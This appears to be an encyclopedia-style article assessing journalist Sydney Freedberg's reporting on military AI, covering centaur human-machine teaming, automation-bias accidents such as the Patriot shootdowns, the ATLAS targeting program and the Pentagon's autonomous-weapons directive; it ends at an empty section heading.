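# Sydney J. Freedberg Jr.'s reporting on military AI and autonomy

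## Freedberg, Breaking Defense and the idea of human-machine teaming

Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. is a journalist who has covered the US military since 1997 and its plans for artificial intelligence for more than a decade. He took up the defense beat at *National Journal*, a Washington magazine on politics and policy. In 2011 he began writing for the news site now called Breaking Defense, where he was deputy editor for the site's first decade. According to his undated official biography, Breaking Defense's *Sydney J. Freedberg Jr*, he holds degrees from Harvard, Cambridge and Georgetown and is a contributing editor who concentrates on cyber, robotics, AI and other technologies that could change warfare. He was still writing in July 2026. His author page, which opens with Breaking Defense's *SDA misses self-imposed deadline on orbital mesh network*, includes two stories from that month, *New drone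 czar’s success hinges on personalities, Pentagon politics* (2026) and *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

Most of his early stories for the site were unrelated to AI, covering subjects such as automatic budget cuts, the Navy's shipbuilding plan, the Law of the Sea treaty and a factory that was making one F-35 engine a week.

Breaking Defense is a trade publication that describes its readers as military, political and industry decision-makers. It started in 2011 as AOL Defense, and Breaking Media bought it in 2013, according to a profile in Small Wars Journal. Breaking Media is a New York trade publisher whose other titles include Above the Law and MedCity News. Several Breaking Defense reporters have beats that touch on AI, including Mark Pomerleau, who covers networks and information warfare, so an article about military AI on the site is not necessarily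 Freedberg's.

Much of the money comes from companies that want to reach those readers. Breaking Defense's *2024 Media Information* (2024), a brochure for advertisers, lists 750,000 visits a month and 60,000 subscribers to the daily newsletter. It offers banner advertisements, sponsored articles, white papers, webcasts, events and a product called "branded journalism". The natural customers are firms that sell weapons and software to the Pentagon, which the reporters also write about. This conflict of interest is ordinary in trade journalism and is not evidence that an advertiser ever influenced one of Freedberg's stories, but it is a good reason to check his stories against documents where they exist. His sources may be the bigger worry, because a reporter on this beat depends on officials, officers and think-tank analysts, most of whom want the programs they describe to succeed.

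### The Third Offset Strategy and the centaur

In much of his reporting on AI, Freedberg tests an idea that he laid out on November 9, 2015. *Centaur Army* (Freedberg, 2015) covered a speech that Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense and the Pentagon's second-ranking official, had given two days earlier at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. Work had spent years thinking about future wars. His host at a Brookings event (2016) recalled that he had been under secretary of the Navy and had led the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for about a year before he returned to the Pentagon in 2014. The main cause he promoted there was the Third Offset Strategy.

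In Pentagon language, an offset is a way to deter a powerful enemy without matching it tank for tank or ship for ship. Work counted two earlier ones. In the 1950s, the United States relied on tactical nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack on Western Europe. In the 1970s, once the Soviet Union had reached nuclear parity, American planners turned to guided weapons that would almost never miss. By 2015, Work had to plan for great powers with as many guided weapons as the United States and the advantage of fighting close to home. Cronk (2015), in *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting*, reported for the Pentagon's own news service that Work wanted to strengthen a weakened conventional deterrent. According to DSIAC's *DOD’s Third Offset Strategy* (2016), Work later summarized the plan as a hypothesis that advances in AI and autonomy would bring a new era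 in which people and machines think and fight together.

Work explained what he meant with a story about chess. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Work thought a 2005 tournament mattered more. By his account, two amateurs with three personal computers won $20,000 against a field of supercomputers and grandmasters. Chess players call this kind of partnership a centaur. In Freedberg's working definition, the software advises and the human makes the final decision about each move. Freedberg thought the idea could appeal to the military because a team might do much better than a person or a program alone, and because officers who dislike the thought of a robot deciding to kill could keep a person in charge.

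Work's best example already in service was the F-35 fighter. Its software correlates and analyzes a great deal of incoming data and displays the result in the pilot's helmet, and the pilot decides what to do. In Freedberg's version of the centaur metaphor, the pilot is the human part and the plane is the horse. Work conceded that the F-35 could not out-turn the much older F-16, but he was sure it would win wars because its pilots would make better decisions. This was a prediction by a senior official of the department that was buying the plane. Freedberg added a small jab, remarking that critics might agree with Work's declaration that the F-35 "is not a fighter plane".

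Freedberg turned for help with the idea to Paul Scharre, who ran the 20YY Future of Warfare Initiative at CNAS. Scharre said that the armed forces had first thought of unmanned systems in isolation, as things to send on dull or dangerous missions, and had then moved toward pairing them with crewed vehicles. The Army, for instance, planned to fly Apache helicopters with Grey Eagle drones that would extend the helicopters' sensors. Tom Greco, head of intelligence at the Army's training command, wondered how a pilot could manage numerous autonomous systems while flying an aircraft, and said that experts at a recent Army conference had discussed centaur chess as a way to solve the problem. Scharre said that most of Work's speech concerned something broader that he called "cognitive teaming", in which computers and people help one another think.

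Scharre was not a disinterested source. Work had founded the program Scharre ran and co-written its first study, on robotics, and the two had spent a lot of time together while Work was developing these ideas. Freedberg disclosed all this dryly, apparently expecting readers to draw their own conclusions. CNAS also promoted the speech on the day the article came out, in a press note titled *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (Scharre, 2015) that also used the term "centaur warfighting". Scharre has since become the think tank's executive vice president. Freedberg quoted no outright opponent of the plan.

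### Where the centaur model stops

Work conceded that some attacks come too fast for this arrangement, including cyberattacks, electronic warfare such as jamming, attacks on satellites, and missiles flying at Mach 6. Freedberg concluded that a few functions, such as cybersecurity and missile-defense lasers, would have to be completely automated because there is "no time for human intervention".

That last phrase is Freedberg's own. In the official transcript, the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work asked for a learning machine that "helps you solve that problem right away", which leaves room for a person somewhere in the process. Freedberg also moved the phrase "at the speed of light". Work used it about learning machines in general, one sentence before he mentioned missiles, and Freedberg attached it with an ellipsis to the end of the missile sentence. The other quotations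 from the speech match the transcript apart from some tidying. Freedberg's reading of Work is fair, though perhaps a bit strong. A missile at Mach 6 covers roughly two kilometers a second, so a crew that detects it 100 kilometers away has about 50 seconds. Someone could approve a launch in that time but could hardly investigate a doubtful radar track.

Work said that his big idea had five building blocks: learning machines, human-machine collaboration, "assisted human operations" (such as wearable electronics and combat apps for troops), teams of manned and unmanned systems, and autonomous weapons. A single network would connect them all. Freedberg never mentioned autonomous weapons, an omission that matters more than what he tidied. He told his readers that the idea was not about machines replacing humans, or even about machines working autonomously alongside them. Anyone who read only Breaking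 Defense's *Centaur Army* would think the Third Offset was more about human-machine teaming than it was.

The article does contain one sign of this. After the speech, Work told reporters about a conversation with Paul Kaminski, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, who imagined a pilot turning knobs to assign missions to four unmanned wingmen. On one setting, a drone would scan a sector and launch if it received no friend-or-foe signal. The pilot would approve this rule in advance, and the drone would apply it to whatever it found. The chess definition requires only that a person make the final decision, but if "launch" means firing a missile, as it seems to, no person makes that decision about a particular target. Freedberg did not question this in 2015, though he later reported at length on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

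The exceptions are probably also less minor than Freedberg suggested. He judged that most of the military Work envisioned would consist of centaurs. But Work designed the strategy to deter Russia and China, and an American planner would expect either country to use jamming, cyberattacks and fast missiles in the first hours of a war. In that war, the automatic functions might determine a good deal before the centaurs had much to do.

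### People and institutions

Work told his audience that America's advantage in the technology would be temporary and that "fast followers" would copy it. He said the country's greatest strength was its people, both in uniform and in industry. Freedberg made this the theme of his article: America's people are the one advantage that China cannot simply copy or steal. Scharre explained that anyone can copy software endlessly, while hardware takes factories and skilled workers, although China's stealth fighters showed that a determined rival can manage it. Good people, training, doctrine and experimentation, he argued, are much harder to reproduce as a package.

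Freedberg illustrated the point with the fall of France in 1940. The French had more tanks than the Germans, with better armor, but no plan to use them for rapid maneuver, so they did not give them radios or independent-minded commanders. The example shows that two armies with similar machines can get very different results, but it gives less support to the claim that Americans in particular will come out ahead. In a passage that Freedberg did not use, Work argued that an authoritarian rival could keep up only by adopting new ways of organizing and fighting, which would change its military and eventually its society. In 1940, however, a dictatorship made better use of its tanks and defeated a republic. Neither Work nor Scharre compared American crews with Chinese or Russian ones.

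Freedberg closed the article with Scharre's warning that if people are America's main advantage, its institutions are its main disadvantage. Scharre described an industrial-age bureaucracy that moves very slowly and turns good ideas into "bloated Death Stars".

Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, had the same worry. In *Man, the Machine, and War*, a War on the Rocks essay on Work's announcement, he asked whether the Pentagon had the capacity to adopt human-machine teaming at all, and thought history gave plenty of reasons to expect bureaucratic inertia to crush it. More than ten years later, news on Freedberg's beat was still relevant to this argument. In July 2026 Breaking Defense reported on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order to put most of the armed services' drone programs under one manager. Jack Shanahan, a retired general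 who had run the Pentagon's AI office, thought the order might prove a master stroke if the new manager had steady backing from the top and worked with the services, but said the result could otherwise end up looking like the office that runs the F-35 program. Work had held up the F-35 as the model of human-machine teaming, but for Shanahan, at least, it had become an example of how the Pentagon gets things wrong. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, objected that the order bypassed the services, which will have to operate the drones and train people to use them. These are forecasts about a single office, and another expert in the story applauded the order, but nobody in the story was worried about the drones themselves.

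### Brittle software and better chess players

Elkus did not want full automation. He cited research on what engineers call the irony of automation, which is that replacing people to make work easier often creates new problems. He also pointed out that the hope of a partnership between people and machines was old. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider had proposed "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, with people setting the goals and judging the results while machines did the routine work. One of Licklider's examples was planning a battle.

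He questioned whether the Pentagon could make such teams work. People's cognitive limits show up at the interface, where they have to understand what the machine is offering. The AI of the time was narrow and often brittle, failing on cases its designers had not foreseen. A machine teammate would also need some representation of the doctrine and habits that soldiers take for granted, and the soldiers would have to learn how the machine works. Finally, the technology overlapped so much with commercial AI and robotics that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the expertise, and rivals could respond in kind. This last objection is the weakest, since Work had already granted that others would follow. The interface objection is harder to answer, because Work in his speech and Freedberg in his article both more or less assume that a person who receives a machine's advice will make good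 use of it.

The chess story was meant to show this, but it is out of date. Elkus described centaur chess as it was then played: the machine searched through enormous numbers of moves, and the human evaluated the results and used intuition to choose. Programs have since become better than people at evaluation too, and one running on an ordinary laptop can now beat any grandmaster. When such a program and its human partner disagree, the human is far more often the one who is mistaken. A human with the final say can therefore improve the team's play only by recognizing the rare cases in which the program is wrong and overruling it. A weak player would probably do best to accept every suggestion. The 2005 result comes from a period when people and programs were good at different things, so it gives no general reason to expect that adding a person helps.

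But war differs from chess in ways that support Work's position. A chess program has all the rules and the full state of the board, and it can practice against itself millions of times. No military system has any of these advantages. Work argued for keeping people involved because automated systems rely on old data while a thinking enemy keeps changing strategy. This argument is better than the chess story, and it doesn't depend on chess, where Deep Blue had beaten a thinking opponent in 1997. It also implies that a person should add the most where the situation is unlike anything in the machine's data, and the least where the task is fast, repetitive and well measured.

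The military's unease about letting robots decide to use lethal force does not depend on whether people or machines perform better. If software came to judge targets more accurately than a human-machine team, an army that kept a person in charge for moral or legal reasons would be accepting worse performance. Neither Work nor Freedberg considered that possibility in 2015, because they assumed that the effective arrangement would also be the acceptable one. Even then, the F-35 pilot was making decisions from a picture that software had assembled. Freedberg's "Artificial Stupidity" articles later examined how far people in that position really check the machine.

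## When soldiers trust machines too much or too little

By June 2017 Freedberg had become much less hopeful about centaurs. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, the first of three articles under that title, he argued that people and software working together are all too often "stupider than the sum of their parts", contrary to the Third Offset's premise that they are more powerful together than apart. The articles belong to a longer series called "The War Algorithm", his name for the battlefield software the Pentagon hoped to build. Crowder (2017), in *As if people weren't dumb enough*, repeated the line for readers of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

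Freedberg's argument starts from the brittleness of the software. Suchi Saria, a Johns Hopkins researcher who works on AI in medicine, told a conference that a system's performance suffers as soon as conditions drift from its training data. Scharre, again Freedberg's main source, said that outside its bounds automation goes "from super smart to super dumb in an instant". A person has to take over at that instant (the handoff). But designers have usually tried to reduce the person's role, so whoever takes over may have had nothing to do for hours and may not know what the machine was doing.

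Freedberg illustrated this with three accidents, which he told readers Scharre had picked. Accidents can show how a team fails but not how often, so these are little evidence for "all too often." They also don't quite show that the team did worse than its parts, since nobody knows how the person or the software would have done alone.

### Air France 447 and the Tesla

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with a junior co-pilot at the controls, when its airspeed sensors froze. The autopilot disconnected because it could not work without their data. In *Artificial Stupidity*, Freedberg (2017) described a crew that never worked out what had happened. The junior co-pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the plane stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The software would normally have overridden his command,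 but the sensor failure had also put the plane into an emergency mode without that protection. The pilots knew this mode only from simulators.

Freedberg credited the protection to the autopilot, but it belongs to the flight-control software, which filters a pilot's commands even when the pilot is flying by hand. The crew therefore lost two kinds of help at the same moment. He also wrote that investigators did not understand why the co-pilot kept pulling, but the Flight Safety Foundation quotes their report as attributing his excessive inputs in the first few seconds to startle and "emotional shock" at the disconnection. This doesn't account for the minutes that followed, but it supports Freedberg's argument better than having no explanation would. The investigators also blamed defective sensors, inadequate training and weak oversight of the airline, according to The Christian Science Monitor's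 *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*.

The Tesla crash involved no handoff from software to driver. In May 2016 Joshua Brown, a Navy veteran, was using Autopilot in Florida when his Tesla drove into a tractor-trailer. The software apparently could not tell the white trailer from the bright sky, so it neither braked nor warned him, and Brown didn't brake either. A few weeks earlier he had posted a video of Autopilot saving him from a collision with another truck. Scharre said that a complacent driver provides only "the illusion of human judgment".

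When Freedberg wrote, one federal agency had cleared Tesla and another was still investigating. That September, according to Fortune's *Tesla's Autopilot Played a 'Major Role' in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017), the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said that the system's "operational limitations" had played a major role. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention, which it traced to overreliance on automation. Freedberg had read the case correctly. The NTSB later reached almost the same finding about another fatal crash, at Delray Beach, Florida, where a car again ran under a semitrailer while its driver relied on the automation. Brown's death was well known by then, but it evidently had not kept the second driver from relying too much on the system.

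### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and eleven days later a Navy F-18, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. Freedberg took most of his account from *Patriot Wars* (2017), a CNAS paper by Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years. Scharre wrote the preface.

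Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at the contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot works lower down, where many planes are friendly. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley said the Army came home "very full of itself". The Army had some reason to be less confident. Ding (2024), a study of military software accidents, cites the government audit that traced Patriot's failure during a Scud attack on Dhahran to a software problem.

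Freedberg wrote that the batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was shot down, which suggests that the machine fired and nobody stopped it, but according to the British inquiry, the battery crew fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder and received no reply, because it had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news report, also reports that the crew fired.

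If that is right, the crew had the decision all along and accepted the machine's answer, which is automation bias rather than a failed handoff. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, used that term for the operators' behavior and blamed a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. The distinction matters because a remedy for drowsy operators does not help an alert one who believes the screen. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), about the ideas of former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, points out that people who get all their data from a machine are not really an independent check on it. The crew that fired on the Tornado had even less information than usual. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture, and they had not loaded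 one of the friend-or-foe codes that all coalition aircraft used. The British inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

The F-18 fits Freedberg's theme better. After the Tornado, commanders wanted threats double-checked before anything fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode so that the software would keep tracking threats, but put the launchers on standby so that it could not shoot. On April 2, by Hawley's account, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who was supervising the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that they should prepare to fire. But only standby had kept the software from firing, and he either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode.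 The first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's plane instead. Freedberg left out the seeker, which makes it hard to see how a missile fired at a false target could reach an aircraft.

Freedberg also left out the official version. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarized a Central Command report in which two batteries and a command center all mistook the plane itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the center ordered the launch of two missiles. Perhaps the investigators counted the "ready" order as a launch order, since Hawley calls it tantamount to one. But the two accounts also disagree about what was on the radar, and Hawley wrote in his 2007 report that the F-18 "was misclassified", which is closer to Central Command's account. Hawley's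 team had read documents from the inquiries, and he is probably right about the launchers. Even so, Freedberg presented the version with the clearest moral as if it were settled.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas in that war, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriots also mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the error rate was about one in 20,000 flights. But real missiles were so rare that the two mistakes made up 18 percent of Patriot's eleven engagements. An operator could learn from long experience that the system was nearly always right about aircraft and still be badly wrong to trust it when it reported a missile.

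### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley places systems like Patriot on the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, between manual control and automation reliable enough to need no help. Their operators have little to do until something unusual happens, and then they have to understand the situation quickly. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

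Freedberg concluded that smart machines require smart humans. Hawley agreed that the Army should train operators longer and keep them in the job until they become proficient, but he is gloomier than Freedberg's article suggests. He is no longer sure what adequate training would mean, because people are very poor at sustained monitoring and simulators do not easily prepare them for the extreme situations in which operators are needed. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats brittleness and opacity as design problems, not operator problems, and argues that a weapon's design largely determines how well people can oversee it in service. It therefore calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The F-18 case is good evidence for this, because an order to get ready would have been harmless if the system had separated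 readiness from permission to fire. However, certification would not have kept experienced operators in the job.

Freedberg offered two remedies from people who build such systems. Matt Johnson, a Navy pilot turned AI researcher, thought engineers should aim for interdependent machines, which work with a person throughout, and were wrong to pursue independent ones. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programs at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, proposed more concretely that the company's MATRIX system stay on from startup as a kind of copilot. When the pilot flew by hand, MATRIX would check the pilot's inputs against safe limits and could offer to take over some tasks. When it flew the aircraft itself, it would return tasks only once the pilot was ready for them.

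This is a sensible answer to Air France 447, but only if the software can keep flying the plane while it waits. The Airbus autopilot disconnected because it had lost the data it needed. Cherepinsky said that designers who don't know how to handle a situation "just hand the control back to the human being", so his remedy depends on designers solving those situations first. It would not have saved Brown, whose car gave no sign that anything was wrong, or the Tornado's crew, because the Patriot software produced the wrong answer without indicating any uncertainty. Saria had stated the requirement more exactly, saying that systems "need to know when they don't know".

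Taking authority away from the machine is also risky. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says units often have no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is coming, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

### What trust costs

Freedberg discussed the danger of too little trust in the last part of Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*. He argued that soldiers will turn off software they find too opaque or unpredictable, and that nobody can answer a cyberattack by hand in microseconds. Two of his sources had accepted less capable software so that people would use it.

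For one contest in analysis software, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, admitted only programs that could explain their reasoning in plain English. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said that this requirement took up about half of the researchers' effort and irritated them a great deal. In most cases it also ruled out the best neural networks, which reduced performance by 20 to 30 percent. But analysts adopted the tools because they could explain the results to their bosses.

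Matheny reported only adoption, which does not show that analysis improved. An explanation may help an analyst catch an error, or it may make the error more convincing. To find out, someone would have to give analysts right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and see which ones they accepted. Freedberg mentioned no such test. Patriot is a discouraging precedent. Engineers had written its rules by hand, and the British inquiry could later say exactly why it mistook the Tornado for a missile. The system's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were far too broad for Iraq. The crew had a minute to decide, and it did not help them that the reasoning could in principle be explained.

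Sikorsky wanted predictability even more than explanations. Cherepinsky's target was one failure in a billion flight hours, which he compared to the chance of a wing falling off. Regulators allow ordinary autopilots to fail much more often because they assume that a pilot will take over. Test flights can't demonstrate the one-in-a-billion rate, because 95 percent confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand helicopters each flying a thousand hours a year would need 3,000 years. Engineers have to argue from the design instead, so Sikorsky chose deterministic software for flight control and rejected machine learning, which Cherepinsky said "cannot be verified and certified."

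That was a good reason in 2017, but verification only shows that a program does what its designers specified. Freedberg noted that the Airbus automation had worked exactly as designed.

### Soldiers who would not let go

In 2020 Freedberg reported on soldiers who, in the experimenters' opinion, trusted their machines too little. His Breaking Defense article *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* covered an Army conference panel that reporters could attend only if they did not name the speakers. The Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had simulated a future company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of drones and ground robots. The robots were meant to organize themselves and respond to threats on their own, but the soldiers "constantly want to interrupt them", one expert said.

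The panelists thought this much human control would lose battles. A robot that sends a picture and waits for approval is slow, and it can't act at all if the enemy jams the link. People who direct every move also prevent the software from finding tactics they would never have thought of. One scientist complained of an "over-emphasis on explainability", and a senior Army scientist compared the robots to a car engine, saying the driver must not be allowed to control the fuel injection.

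The comparison is poor, because a bad decision about fuel doesn't kill a stranger, and Freedberg remarked that people do not let such processes decide when to take a life. The experiment is also weaker evidence than his headline suggests. He reported no figures and no count of how often an interruption prevented a mistake. He described the simulation as radically simplified and said AI could not yet do the same job in the real world. Interrupting such a system may waste time in the simulation but still reflect good sense about the battlefield. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations*, which credits Freedberg, says that the slower units lost to units with less human involvement, whereas his article presents losing only as a prediction. The Smithsonian article also quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons,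 as objecting that partial human oversight "will evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war".

Other work from that year does not suggest that soldiers always meddle. Army Research Laboratory's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020) described a simulation in which crews and AI agents showed trust and cohesion. Government Executive (2020) reported on an idea for building trust by having operators practice with a robot in simulation and shape its behavior before taking it into the field, but the experiment was inconclusive. The Army's physical robots were far behind the simulated ones. Breaking Defense (2020) quoted soldiers who had managed only "very limited waypoint navigation" and who wanted microphones on the vehicles.

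Freedberg does not seem to have covered DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, the most famous contest between a person and military AI in 2020. That August, an AI agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in five straight simulated dogfights (DARPA, 2020). The result did not show whether a pilot would trust such software in the air.

### Limits that no longer hold

Some of the technical limits in the 2017 articles are out of date. Freedberg cited software that had described a baby with a toothbrush as a boy holding a baseball bat, but current models routinely caption such photographs correctly. He wrote that AI could not yet read between the lines of a patient's symptoms or make sense of contradictory data, and general-purpose models now do both, though not always reliably. He also said a gifted commander can see where an enemy is vulnerable. It is harder to establish whether current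 models could do this, because battles have no known correct answers to check theirs against.

Matheny's researchers at IARPA gave up performance for methods that people could actually follow, and the requirement to explain answers took half of their effort. A language model now meets that requirement easily, because it can explain any answer in fluent English. But its explanation is less useful, since it need not describe the computation that produced the answer. Developers can still make the same trade as Matheny's researchers. Americans for Responsible Innovation still lists brittleness among the main operational risks of military AI.

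Machine learning has also flown a fighter jet. In September 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), an AI-controlled F-16 maneuvered against a human-piloted one over the California desert. Edwards Air Force Base, which hosted the flights, says the high risk had historically kept machine learning out of such aircraft. Cherepinsky's view that the technology was not ready for the real world has therefore not held up for experimental flight, though a few test flights are far too few to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Safety pilots in the AI's jet could disengage it but never needed to during the dogfights. As test pilots, they had good reason to expect trouble, whereas a squadron pilot who had flown with the same software for a thousand uneventful hours would be more likely to trust it too much,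 as Joshua Brown did with Tesla's Autopilot.

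## Who decides to fire: the ATLAS dispute and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

In early 2019 the US Army asked companies for ideas on software to help armored-vehicle crews find and aim at targets. It called the program the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS. The news site Quartz reported that the Army wanted to turn tanks into "AI-powered killing machines". Freedberg answered in March with a four-part series, "The 'Killer Robots' Debate". He thought Quartz was wrong about ATLAS, but he also found that Pentagon policy left much more room for such machines than officials usually implied.

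### From the sensors to the palm switch

Freedberg described the sequence in the first part, Breaking Defense's *ATLAS*. Machine-learning software would compare data from several sensors, perhaps on several vehicles, to defeat camouflage and decoys. It would then show the crew a list of "objects of interest". Freedberg noticed that even the engineers had to stop themselves from saying "target". When someone picked an object, ATLAS would swing the gun onto it. The gunner would look through the sights, which gave the closest view available, and decide whether to shoot. Firing required a person to press a palm switch. Bob Stephan, the project officer, said the firing pin would never reach the weapon otherwise.

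Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the Army could easily eliminate the approval step. Freedberg conceded that someone could rig a motor to press the switch, so his statement that ATLAS would be "physically incapable" of pulling the trigger holds only until somebody modifies the vehicle. He also reported that the Army would first demonstrate ATLAS on a 50 mm gun that it wanted for its future Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle. He called this interesting but should have pursued it, because when nobody is inside the vehicle, the order to fire has to reach the gun as an electronic signal, and Stephan's mechanical guarantee no longer applies.

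Russell also worried about automation bias, which had contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. He wanted crews to look for targets themselves instead of waiting for the machine to suggest them. Don Reago, who directed the Army's night-vision laboratory, replied that soldiers could turn ATLAS off, scan with their own eyes (if necessary by sticking their heads out of the hatch), edit the list, and make the final check through the sights. Scharre thought small details would matter. He expected bright red crosshairs around an object to encourage people to shoot, and a yellow marking, together with training that stressed courts-martial for killing civilians, to make them cautious.

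These safeguards are sensible, but they take time, and the Army's solicitation required a system that could do everything from finding a target to engaging it "at least 3X faster" than crews did by hand. Suppose a crew now needs 15 seconds, including six for the gunner's last look. ATLAS would have to cut the total to five, which would be impossible unless the gunner looked for less time. Freedberg reported no timings, so it is impossible to know whether the Army's speed requirement was compatible with its safeguards.

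He was more interested in the wording. In *Fear & Loathing In AI*, the second part in Breaking Defense, Russell pointed out that "acquire, identify, and engage targets" was essentially the United Nations' definition of lethal autonomy. Freedberg explained that the military uses "lethality" for almost any improvement to a weapon, including a better sensor, and that "engage" can mean talk, as when officers in Iraq "engaged" tribal elders over tea. Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI office, saw the danger within hours and contacted the Army to head off a "firestorm". The Army added a paragraph promising to follow Directive 3000.09 but did not change the program, so the paragraph's value depended on what the directive required.

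### What the 2012 directive required

The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. When Freedberg used it in a query, Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith advised him not to suggest that the department had set requirements in those terms. Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the policy, told him the same thing about it. Freedberg introduced Scharre as a former Army Ranger and technologist, and mentioned only in the last part of the series that he had worked on the policy.

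The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets, and even choose when to fire.

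ATLAS was therefore semi-autonomous as long as the crew picked the target. The directive didn't require the palm switch, because it would have allowed software to time the shot once a gunner had selected a target. Russell's objection was stronger than Freedberg's article suggested, because the Army could have removed the switch without triggering the directive's special review.

Three kinds of weapon were exempt from that review:

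- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, under human supervision and without selecting people as targets;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The Navy's Aegis missile-defense system, which a crew can set to fire on its own, is the standard example of supervised defense. Any other weapon with this much autonomy needed senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers had to confirm, among other things, that commanders could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that testing was realistic, and that lawyers had examined the weapon. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary of defense could waive everything except the legal review.

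Freedberg's 2019 summary of the Pentagon's rules was useful and quoted them at some length, but it contained several mistakes. He listed the approving officials as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two deputy secretaries. The latter were actually under secretaries, one for policy and one for acquisition, technology and logistics. (Scharre later made an error too, naming the Vice Chairman as an approver under the old version.) Freedberg mentioned the approval required before development but not the one required before fielding. He also described a rule for unmanned platforms that lose communications as if it covered semi-autonomous weapons in general.

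Freedberg's serious mistake was writing that the directive explicitly banned supervised autonomous weapons from selecting people as targets. The directive only denied such weapons the exemption from senior review, so one that targeted people could go ahead if it passed that review. Scharre described the policy more accurately in the same article when he compared it to a stop sign rather than a red light.

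### The barrier Freedberg found

Smith also told Freedberg that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". This was news, and Human Rights Watch (2023) cited his article for it four years later. But five days after the article was published, Freedberg wrote that nobody had ever used the waiver. Smith had not said that, and her statement did not rule out a waiver, because a weapon that received one would not have had to undergo the review either. By 2023, Breaking Defense listed a waiver as one of two possible explanations for her statement.

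Freedberg concluded that the barrier to autonomous weapons was the military's culture rather than its rules, and that the military was not building killer robots because it "doesn't want them". Every officer and official he had asked over at least eight years wanted AI to help people, not replace them. Ryan McCarthy, the Army's under secretary, told him that a human was needed to understand context and take the shot.

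Officials have been impressively consistent in what they tell Freedberg, but some of them may have misunderstood their own rules. A former official whose Pentagon office later rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. Lawfare described the same misperception. An officer who thinks a weapon is illegal has little reason to ask for one, so part of what Freedberg attributed to culture may have been a misunderstanding of policy that explaining the rules would correct.

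### The case for a ban

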